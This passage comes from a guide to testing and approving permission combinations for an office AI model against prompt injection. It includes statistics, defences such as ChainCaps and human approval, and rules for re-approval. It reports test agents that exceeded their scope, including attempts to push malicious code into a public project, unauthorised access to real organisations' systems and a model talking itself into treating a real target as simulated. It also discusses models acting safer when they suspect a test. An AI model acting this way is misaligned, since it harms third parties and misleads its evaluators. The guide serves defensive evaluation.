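Nearly all the failures therefore depended on the whole sequence. The one "success" with harmless text came from a marker file on the test machine, not from an attacker's text. An office can run this check with little effort by repeating only the failed cases, with harmless text in place of the planted text.

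The controls also give some evidence about a defence. Removing the stored material just before the final task cut successful attacks from 72 to 5, but an office that did this every time would lose the benefit of memory.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose each run has the same probability p of ending in a forbidden outcome, and no run affects another. The probability of n clean runs is then:

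(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

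An office would need 300 clean runs of each configuration to bound the rate near 1%. That makes 2,100 runs for the example assistant's seven boundary sets, 3,000 for the ten configurations that cover every triple of permissions, and 9,600 for all 32. In Feng and colleagues' study, the median run used about 155,000 input tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word). At that length, 2,100 runs would use about 326 million input tokens, and a few very long runs could raise the total considerably.

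The office can save some of this effort because three of the seven boundary sets should be unsafe, and one confirmed failure is enough to show that a set is unsafe. Only the four maximal safe sets need 300 clean runs each, or 1,200 in all.

If one run in 300 fails, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, and with two failures it rises to about 2.1%. The tester should set the number of runs in advance and keep every valid result. If the tester repairs the assistant after a failure and repeats only the failed case, counting the other 299 runs as evidence about the repaired version would be misleading. Zhang and colleagues allowed a repeat only when a problem such as a timeout or a broken connection had spoiled the run.

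Each bound also has a 5% chance of error. If seven configurations all had true failure rates at the limit, the chance that at least one passed 300 runs without a failure would be 30%, and with 32 configurations it would be 81%. To keep the overall chance of such an error below 5% for seven configurations, the office would need about 490 runs of each without a failure.

Even a true rate of 1% may be too high. An office that received 100 hostile emails a year would have a 63% chance of at least one successful attack that year. The acceptable rate depends on how often the assistant will face the tested situation and how bad the outcome would be.

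An upper bound also applies only to the conditions tested. QwQ-32B leaked in none of its 40 runs in Leong's experiment, which put the upper bound on its leak rate at 7.2%, yet it leaked every time in the later test. Something in the set-up had probably changed, and more runs under the original conditions would not have revealed it.

### Attackers who adapt

The bound holds only if future attacks resemble those in the test, but an attacker can search for attacks that work. Suppose one wording in a thousand always makes the assistant leak a file, and no other wording ever does. A tester who tries 300 random wordings has a 74% chance of seeing no leak, in which case they would conclude that the leak rate is probably below 1%. An attacker who finds the right wording can still make the assistant leak the file every time.

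More runs with the same emails would not solve this problem. If a tester has ten emails and sends each one 30 times, the 300 runs give a good estimate of how the assistant responds to those ten, but little evidence of how it would respond to an eleventh.

A better test includes an attacker that learns from each attempt, as Feng and colleagues' attacking agent does. If the assistant refuses a request, the attacker rewords it or divides the task differently. If the assistant never opens the document that contains the planted text, the attacker plants text somewhere else. Feng and colleagues did not compare fixed and adaptive attacks with the same goals, so their results don't show how much adapting helps. They argue that their high success rates show its value, because attacks succeeded in 90.6% of runs while the tested agents completed harmless tasks in only 70.5%, but those rates measure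 different outcomes with different checks.

Even when a test uses an adaptive attacker, a result with no successful attacks applies only to attackers with similar skill and a similar number of attempts. This is why Nasr, Carlini and colleagues could break defences that had done well in earlier tests. An office should state how many attempts the attacker had and what information it could see, for example whether it knew the assistant's system prompt.

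### Runs that affect one another

If one run can leave something for the next, the runs are not independent. Suppose a tester makes 300 runs in 30 groups of ten, and the runs in each group share a memory. In the first run of a group, the assistant might save a note that an email looks suspicious, then avoid the attack in the other nine runs because of that note. In the extreme case, all ten runs in a group have the same result. The tester then has only 30 independent observations, and the upper bound is 9.5% instead of 1%.

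Partial dependence has a smaller effect. For groups of m runs whose results have a correlation of ρ, statisticians often estimate the effective number of runs as:

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, 300 runs in groups of ten are equivalent to about 158 independent runs, which raises the bound to 1.9%. But ρ can't be estimated if no run fails, so it is safer to start every test from a fresh copy of the memory and count a whole sequence of sessions as one run.

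Similar test cases cause the same problem even without shared memory. Zhang and colleagues produced their 328 cases from 79 basic designs, and they warn that cases from the same design are not statistically independent. If all the cases from each design had the same result, finding no failures in the full set would give an upper bound on the failure rate of 3.7% instead of 0.9%. They also ran each case only once, so they can't distinguish a case that always fails from one that fails occasionally.

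### Measuring an interaction

If an agent fails with two permissions on, one of them alone might have caused the failure, rather than the combination. To find out, a tester can run the same attacks with both permissions on, with each one alone, and with neither.

In an invented example, the assistant has W and P on and X off, and it can fetch any web address, so a leak is possible even without S. The tester varies S and M. Each test begins with a hostile email on Monday and ends with an ordinary task on Tuesday. The tester makes 300 runs of each condition:

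| | S off | S on |
|---|---|---|
| M off | 6 leaks (2%) | 30 leaks (10%) |
| M on | 9 leaks (3%) | 75 leaks (25%) |

By itself, S adds 8 percentage points to the original 2%, and M adds 1. If their effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 2 + 8 + 1 = 11%. The observed rate is 25%, so the interaction is 14 points:

interaction = both − S alone − M alone + neither = 25 − 10 − 3 + 2 = 14

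A likely reason is that memory preserves the attacker's instruction until Tuesday, which gives the assistant a second chance to send the file. A tester who tested memory only without S would have seen a one-point increase and might have considered it harmless.

The estimate's standard error is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p)/n over the four conditions, or about 3.3 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7.5 to 20.5 points. With only 30 runs per condition, the interval would be about −6 to 34 points, and the tester couldn't tell whether there was any interaction.

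The answer can also depend on whether the tester expects the effects to add or multiply. S alone multiplies the leak rate by 5 and M alone by 1.5. If the effects multiply, the two together would raise the rate from 2% to 15%. If they add, the rate would rise to 11%. The 25% here is well above both predictions, but a result of 13% would fall between them. The sum is usually more useful for deciding on permissions, because comparing the result with it shows how many extra leaks the combination would cause.

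The table is less informative if harm is impossible in some of the conditions. If the office limited which addresses the assistant could fetch, both rates with S off might fall to zero because the assistant had no way to send data out. Xie and colleagues' tests of paired skills had a similar weakness.

### The test set-up as a configuration

A tester also gives an agent permissions, so the test itself can cause harm. The test configuration may be more dangerous than the finished product, because testers often switch off safeguards to see what the model can do. OpenAI had switched off safeguards for this reason before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and two other organisations reported incidents from tests in the same year.

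The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models in July 2026. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers, the filters that normally block misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, which a human reviewer stopped. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

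Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none, but they had only 44 runs between them, too few to show that they never would. The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them, so it is hard to tell how many of the nine Mythos 5 runs would have gone wrong in isolation.

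The exercise itself may have contributed to the agents' behavior. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behavior, because some agents also acted this way when they had what they needed. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone because it hadn't thought this necessary.

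Anthropic checked its own records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. A tester who relied on the written description of the configuration would have recorded the wrong permissions.

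Anthropic found the three incidents in 6 of 141,006 runs. That proportion is a poor estimate of how often a model would attack a real system, because it depends on how many runs gave the model both the opportunity and a reason to do so. Four of the six runs used the same scenario. The earliest incidents happened in April, and Anthropic discovered them in late July. By the time of its report, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the incidents.

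The models had mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 continued even after recognising that it was probably attacking a real system, whereas a newer internal model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison.

For the example assistant, the office should list forbidden outcomes for the tests as well as for the product. These might include contact with a real person, access to a real system and anything left behind that a later run could find. The test for leaks under {W, P, X} still needs a route for data to leave the machine, because without one no leak could occur. The office can provide invented private files and direct all outgoing traffic to a server that only records it. Feng and colleagues similarly ran their own email, payment and messaging services for the agents to use, and Zhang and colleagues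 sent network traffic to a decoy on the test machine.

Before the first run, someone should try to reach the internet from inside the test machine, since a prompt that denies access doesn't block it. AISI discovered its own incident through general security monitoring, three days after the behaviour began. It now plans to monitor its tests as they happen and to check that agents can solve each task in the intended way. Anthropic recommends telling the model clearly which systems it may attack.

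### When a model suspects a test

A model that thinks its environment is simulated may become more or less careful, depending on the test. In a hacking exercise, it has less reason to hold back. During one of Anthropic's runs, Mythos 5 considered that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that the environment was simulated. An office assistant that suspects a safety test may instead become more careful than it would be in real use, which would make it look safer than it is.

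Follow-up work on the AISI runs in October 2026 shows how hard it is to separate this effect from a model's general behaviour. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted the run from a particular point in its transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack again in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The 83% applies only to runs that have already reached that point, so it is compatible with the much lower share of complete runs that went wrong. AISI also found that Mythos 5 often continued after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test.

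XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models did better. Training could have improved, or the newer models could have detected that they were being tested. If they detected the tests, their low rates would be weak evidence of how they behave in actual use.

An office can make its tests harder for the assistant to recognise by using realistic files and mixing attacks with ordinary tasks. It should check invented names and addresses against real ones before using them, because the fictional company in one of Anthropic's scenarios shared its name with a real website. It can also compare the assistant's behaviour in tests with its logs from daily work. If the assistant asks for confirmation far more often in tests than in comparable office tasks, the test results probably make it look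 safer than it is.

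## Deciding what to grant, and when to decide again

Once the office has its test results, it still has to choose a configuration. It can do so in three steps:

1. Reject every configuration that contains a minimal unsafe set.
2. Discard the dominated ones, which another option equals or beats in every respect for the task at hand.
3. Choose among the rest by what the task needs and which harm the owner can least accept.

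Rejection comes first so that nobody trades a forbidden outcome for convenience.

### A worked decision

Suppose the example assistant must read and answer mail, which requires W and S. Eight of the 32 configurations have both. Five of those contain {W, P, S}, {W, P, X} or {W, M, X}, which leaves {W, S}, {W, S, M} and {W, S, X}.

With any of the three configurations, an outsider's text could cause the assistant to send false messages. {W, S, M} also allows false notes in memory, and {W, S, X} allows code to destroy files. If answering mail never requires code, X adds danger and no benefit, so {W, S} dominates {W, S, X}. {W, S, X} also calls for caution because the assistant could send itself an instruction and read it in a later session. Unless the harness filters out such messages, the mailbox works as memory and {W, S, X} contains {W, M, X}.

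The choice between {W, S} and {W, S, M} depends on the owner. An office that handles large payments might refuse memory because a false note about a bank account could cost it a great deal. One that answers routine enquiries might accept the risk for the sake of better replies. Each refusal has a cost, which the office can partly make up for:

| Refused | What the office loses | Partial substitute |
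|---|---|---|
| P | The assistant can't check a contract before answering a client | An employee pastes in the relevant paragraph, and only that paragraph could leak |
| M | The assistant forgets how each client likes things done | Staff write the preferences into its fixed instructions |
| X | The assistant can't analyse figures or draw charts | A calculator tool that does only arithmetic |

The procedure can also rule out every configuration. If the office forbids leaks of confidential mail, {W, S} is unsafe by itself and all eight configurations fail. The office must then give up the task, accept the risk or add a control that makes the combination safer.

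### What official guidance asks about combinations

Most published guidance would not help the administrator with the first step, because it treats risks or permissions one at a time. For example, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), from a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has separate entries for tool misuse, unexpected code execution and memory poisoning.

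OWASP's entry on tool misuse does cover combinations of tools. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* mentions "unsafe chaining" of tools in its summary of the entry. *Living off the Agent*, from the security company Aviatrix, paraphrases the entry as including tools that together produce an outcome no single tool was authorised to produce. An administrator could not tell from either description which combinations to reject. OWASP also recommends "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as granting only the autonomy a task needs. But {W, P, S} would satisfy that principle if the task needed all three permissions.

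Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* has seven questions, on credentials, logs, user control, the model's built-in safeguards, limits within tools, screening of inputs and outputs, and testing for prompt injection. None covers which combination of permissions the agent has, whether it keeps memory or whether it can run code. An office could answer yes to all seven even if its assistant had all five permissions.

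Google's *Focus on Agents* explains that an agent can read sensitive data and then leak it through a tool, and it warns about memory that isn't isolated between users. It advises keeping tools and actions to a minimum and adapting them to each request, but it sets no rule about combinations. Meta's Rule of Two is unusual in having a rule of that kind.

NIST's SP 800-53 is a general catalogue of security controls. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) uses individual controls from it, such as least privilege, and adds a method for combining them.

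### Separate agents and isolated code

An office that needs private files could divide the work between two agents with no shared store. A mail agent with {W, S} answers correspondence. A records agent with {P, M} finds contract clauses for the staff, who copy what they need into a reply.

People will copy text between the two agents, so each should remain safe when they do. If an employee pastes a client's email into the records agent, that agent now holds an outsider's text, and its configuration is in effect {W, P, M}, which is still safe. If the agent could also run code on a networked machine, the same paste would create {W, P, X}. If an employee pastes a contract clause into the mail agent, that agent could leak the clause but not the rest of the contract.

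Isolating code helps less, because an assistant that answers mail can still send data out through S. To prevent recurring code, the office could run programs only in sessions that can't read the memory. It could also give programs copies of files, so a destructive command leaves the originals intact.

### Human approval

The office could instead grant {W, P, S} and have a person approve each outgoing message. Google calls giving the user the final say "a powerful safeguard" and says it guarantees that the agent's planned action matches what the user intended, but gives no measurements. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that confident, polished explanations have misled people into approving harmful actions, and OWASP counts this among its ten risks. They give no error rate either, so the office would have to measure how well its staff review requests.

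Reviewers sometimes catch serious attacks, as one did in AISI's cybersecurity exercise, but even a fairly good reviewer may not be enough. Suppose one hostile email in ten leads the assistant to propose a harmful message, and reviewers catch 80% of these messages. Then 2% of hostile emails succeed, and an office that receives 100 a year has an 87% chance of at least one successful attack. Reviewers may also do worse against attackers, who can make a harmful message look routine.

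To measure this, the office could mix made-up harmful requests into the normal queue and make sure approving one sends nothing. If it used 30 and staff caught them all, they might still miss up to 9.5% of such requests in the long run. Each request should show the actual recipient, text and attachments, because the assistant's explanation may be misleading.

The number of approval requests probably matters too. *Focus on Agents* recommends approval for any action that alters user data or acts on the user's behalf, which would include every reply. The self-assessment mentions only state-changing or irreversible actions with high consequences. The narrower rule gives reviewers more time for each request, but someone has to decide correctly which actions are serious.

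### Budgets that shrink as data moves

Another approach is to restrict where each piece of information may go from the moment the agent reads it. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the summary. The agent has permission for every step, but the salaries should never have left the company, a problem the paper calls "permission laundering".

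Their software, ChainCaps, sits between the agent and its tools and works in three steps:

1. Each piece of data gets a budget when it enters, which is the set of places it may still go. An entry names an operation and its scope, such as writing to one folder or sending to one web address.
2. When a tool produces something new, the result keeps only the destinations that the tool and all its inputs allow.
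3. Before a call that has an outside effect, ChainCaps checks that the destination is in the budget of everything that contributed to the call. If it isn't, ChainCaps blocks the call unless it comes with a signed, single-use exemption.

The second step uses this formula, where Pass(tool) is the largest budget that the tool's output may have:

B(output) = Pass(tool) ∩ B(input 1) ∩ … ∩ B(input k)

Budgets can only shrink, because intersecting them never adds a destination. If the web figures may go anywhere but the salaries may appear only on the user's screen, the summary may appear only there too. Jiang and colleagues prove that, without an exemption, no allowed call sends data to a destination forbidden for any of its original sources. The proof assumes that the budgets are correct and that ChainCaps can detect all the relevant data movements.

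ChainCaps can't determine which parts of the context window influenced the model's next output, so it applies one budget to everything the model writes. If the example assistant opened a contract for display only, ChainCaps would block every later email in that session, including unrelated replies. Resetting the budget between tasks reduced wrongful blocks in a set of difficult legitimate tasks from 45% to 20%. The reset is safe only if no private text remains in memory without its restrictions.

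For the main test, Jiang and colleagues wrote 82 tasks, 56 of them attacks and 26 legitimate. They ran each task three times on five models, with and without ChainCaps.

| Model | Attacks successful without ChainCaps | Attacks successful with it | Legitimate tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
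| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

All five models completed every legitimate task without ChainCaps, so it interfered little with their work on these tasks. The attack tasks concentrate on dangerous combinations, so the attack success rates without ChainCaps don't estimate the risk in ordinary office work. If the three runs of each attack always agreed, Qwen's record of no successful attacks would amount to 56 independent observations, and its true attack success rate could be as high as 5.2%.

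The remaining failures mostly involved indirect prompt injection, shell commands and code that ran later. For example, an agent can write a script and run it afterwards, moving data where ChainCaps can't track it. An office using ChainCaps would still need the operating system to limit what programs can do.

ChainCaps also depends on its manifests, the files that describe each tool and data source. Jiang and colleagues tested three kinds:

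| Manifests | Attacks blocked | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

With the naive manifests, ChainCaps stopped only about a quarter of the attacks and disrupted half the legitimate work. The percentages are consistent with a test of as few as 11 attacks, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is large. The checklist result is encouraging for offices without an expert. A tool's maker could still write a misleading manifest, and ChainCaps would enforce it as written.

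### Policies for a whole tool chain

Schneider and colleagues' system checks a combination of tools before the agent starts work. Each tool has a policy that specifies the sensitivity of the data it handles (public, internal, confidential or restricted), whether the data may leave the organisation, which parts of the network the tool may use and how long a session may last. The system combines the policies of all the tools in a session, keeping the strictest value for each setting, and refuses the session if the result is contradictory.

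Checking the tools in pairs would miss some conflicts. Suppose one tool is allowed to run in network zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C. Every pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three.

Schneider and colleagues tried every pair and triple of 16 policies covering 32 tools. In the strict mode, every tool must have clearance for the most sensitive data in the session. The looser mode drops this requirement but still keeps non-public data from reaching tools that would send it outside.

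| Mode | Pairs blocked, out of 120 | Triples blocked, out of 560 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 79.2% | 95.5% |
| Looser | 42.5% | 60.5% |

These figures don't show how many of the blocked combinations were dangerous. In strict mode, 91 of the 95 blocked pairs failed because the two policies had different sensitivity levels. The email policy conflicted with all the others in both modes, so an office that wanted its assistant to consult an internal wiki and then answer a client would have to rewrite a policy.

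Schneider and colleagues argue that an office can correct a wrongful block but can't undo a leak. This is a good reason to be strict, as long as staff don't respond by labelling their tools leniently. The researchers expect developers to prefer permissive policies for their own tools, so they propose that a central security team set minimum classifications. They also suggest splitting long chains of tools into shorter ones. Data that passes from one chain to the next then needs a label, because the software treats unlabelled input as public.

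A single sensitivity label also can't express a rule such as "this file may go to client A but not client B", but a ChainCaps budget can. Jiang and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on GPT-5.1 and found that ChainCaps blocked 59.5% of them, compared with 16.1% for a simplified system of labels. The live results were much stronger, which is hard to explain unless many of the recordings contained no harmful step to block. Combined policies have the advantage of giving the office a verdict before the agent has read anything. Sessions also need monitoring, since an agent may open a more sensitive file than its tool's policy was written for. Schneider and colleagues have a component for this but demonstrated it on only three scenarios.

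### Two runs with the same permissions

Some harms depend on the order of events, which a list of permissions doesn't record. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, October 2026) compares two runs of an agent that is dealing with a failed software release. The agent is permitted to select an unreviewed version, record a review, and direct customers' traffic to the selected version. In the acceptable run, it does all three in that order. In the other run, it skips the review, so customers receive unreviewed software.

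Both runs have the same permissions and end with the same action. A check based only on permissions must therefore give the same result for both, so it either allows the harmful run or blocks the acceptable one.

Approving a configuration can therefore limit what an agent can do, but it can't ensure that every permitted run is acceptable. Suppose a supplier emails new bank details to the example assistant, which has {W, S, M}. The assistant might forward them to the accounts department after an employee has confirmed them by telephone, or forward them immediately. The configuration allows both, so the office needs a separate rule that blocks the message until someone records the confirmation.

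Zhu and Wang propose a checker that runs outside the model. Someone first approves a structured description of the task, including the permitted sequences of actions, the resources and any outstanding obligations. When the agent changes its plan, the checker verifies that the new plan fits the description, and it checks again before each action takes effect.

The test used 48 pairs of cases, each with an acceptable run and one that had drifted from the approved task. With only a list of allowed actions, 33 of the 48 drifted runs reached a forbidden state. With the full checker, none did, and all 48 acceptable runs finished. A simpler checker that used the history of actions also prevented every forbidden state, but it let through 11 drifted runs with other faults, such as an out-of-date authorisation.

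Zhu and Wang wrote the cases by hand and used no live language model, so these results don't show how often real agents drift. The method also requires specifying the permitted sequences in advance, which is probably easier for a software release than for a mailbox.

### Widening and withdrawing permissions during work

An office could also start with few permissions and add more only when a task needs them. *AgentBetta* (Babu, 2026) tests a controller that does this. When an attempt fails, the controller works out what was missing, such as a tool or a larger context window, and adds only that. It can request a permission but can't grant one. After a success, it may reduce one thing and repeat the task in a safe test environment. It keeps the reduction only if the task still succeeds.

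AgentBetta succeeded in 53 of 58 simulated tasks (91.38%), one fewer than an agent that had everything from the start. It had a median of zero tools available, compared with five for that agent. An agent with a fixed minimal configuration succeeded in only four tasks. Results with real models were mixed, and a specialised coding agent did far better on a small set of programming problems.

Babu also made 2,393 attempts to reduce one thing after a success, and the task still succeeded in 56.41% of them. All 15 attempts to reduce memory failed. No attempt removed a permission, so the study gives no direct evidence on whether an office can withdraw permissions this way. Babu warns that changing one thing at a time may miss interactions, and that stronger security claims would need tests with complex tool chains, indirect prompt injection and persistent state.

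Success at the task also doesn't show that the enlarged configuration is safe. Suppose the example assistant has {W, S, M}, can't answer a question about a contract and requests P. The request is reasonable, but granting it would complete {W, P, S}, so whoever decides has to consider the whole configuration. After withdrawing P, the office would also have to end the session and delete any private notes before the assistant handled more mail.

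### What ends an approval

An approval applies to the agent as the office tested it. Six kinds of change should prompt a new decision, though some of the earlier work remains useful after each.

| Change | What the office can reuse | What it has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The rules and test cases | All measured rates, and a check for new routes that a more capable model might find |
| New tool | Results for configurations without the tool | The closure calculation, and tests with the tool on |
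| New data source | Results in which the agent couldn't read the source | Tests for leaks from it and for planted text in it |
| New user | Results on outside attacks, if the user has the same access and a separate memory | Tests of access rights, shared memory and misuse |
| Longer task | Results for short tasks, and the failures they revealed | Tests of complete sequences at the new length |
| Larger memory | Results with M off | Tests that start from a copy of the current memory |

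A new tool may provide permissions that the office has already considered. A calendar, for example, counts as W because it can receive invitations from strangers, and as S because it can send invitations. Adding it to the records agent would change the agent's permissions from {P, M} to {W, P, S, M}, which is unsafe.

If the tool really is a sixth permission, the office can extend its earlier test plan with only six new configurations, as long as the model and harness haven't changed. The ten configurations that covered every triple of the first five permissions count as tests with the new one off. To complete the coverage of all triples, the office reruns the six configurations that covered every pair with the new permission on.

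Memory can grow without anyone changing a setting, so no obvious event prompts a review. An expiry date would help. Schneider and colleagues limit each session to the shortest time that any of its tools allows, with a default of 48 hours, and Zhu and Wang suspend a task when a relevant policy or fact changes. Approval of a whole configuration could last longer. If the office tested the assistant with twenty notes in memory, it might repeat the memory tests when there are forty, and every three months regardless.
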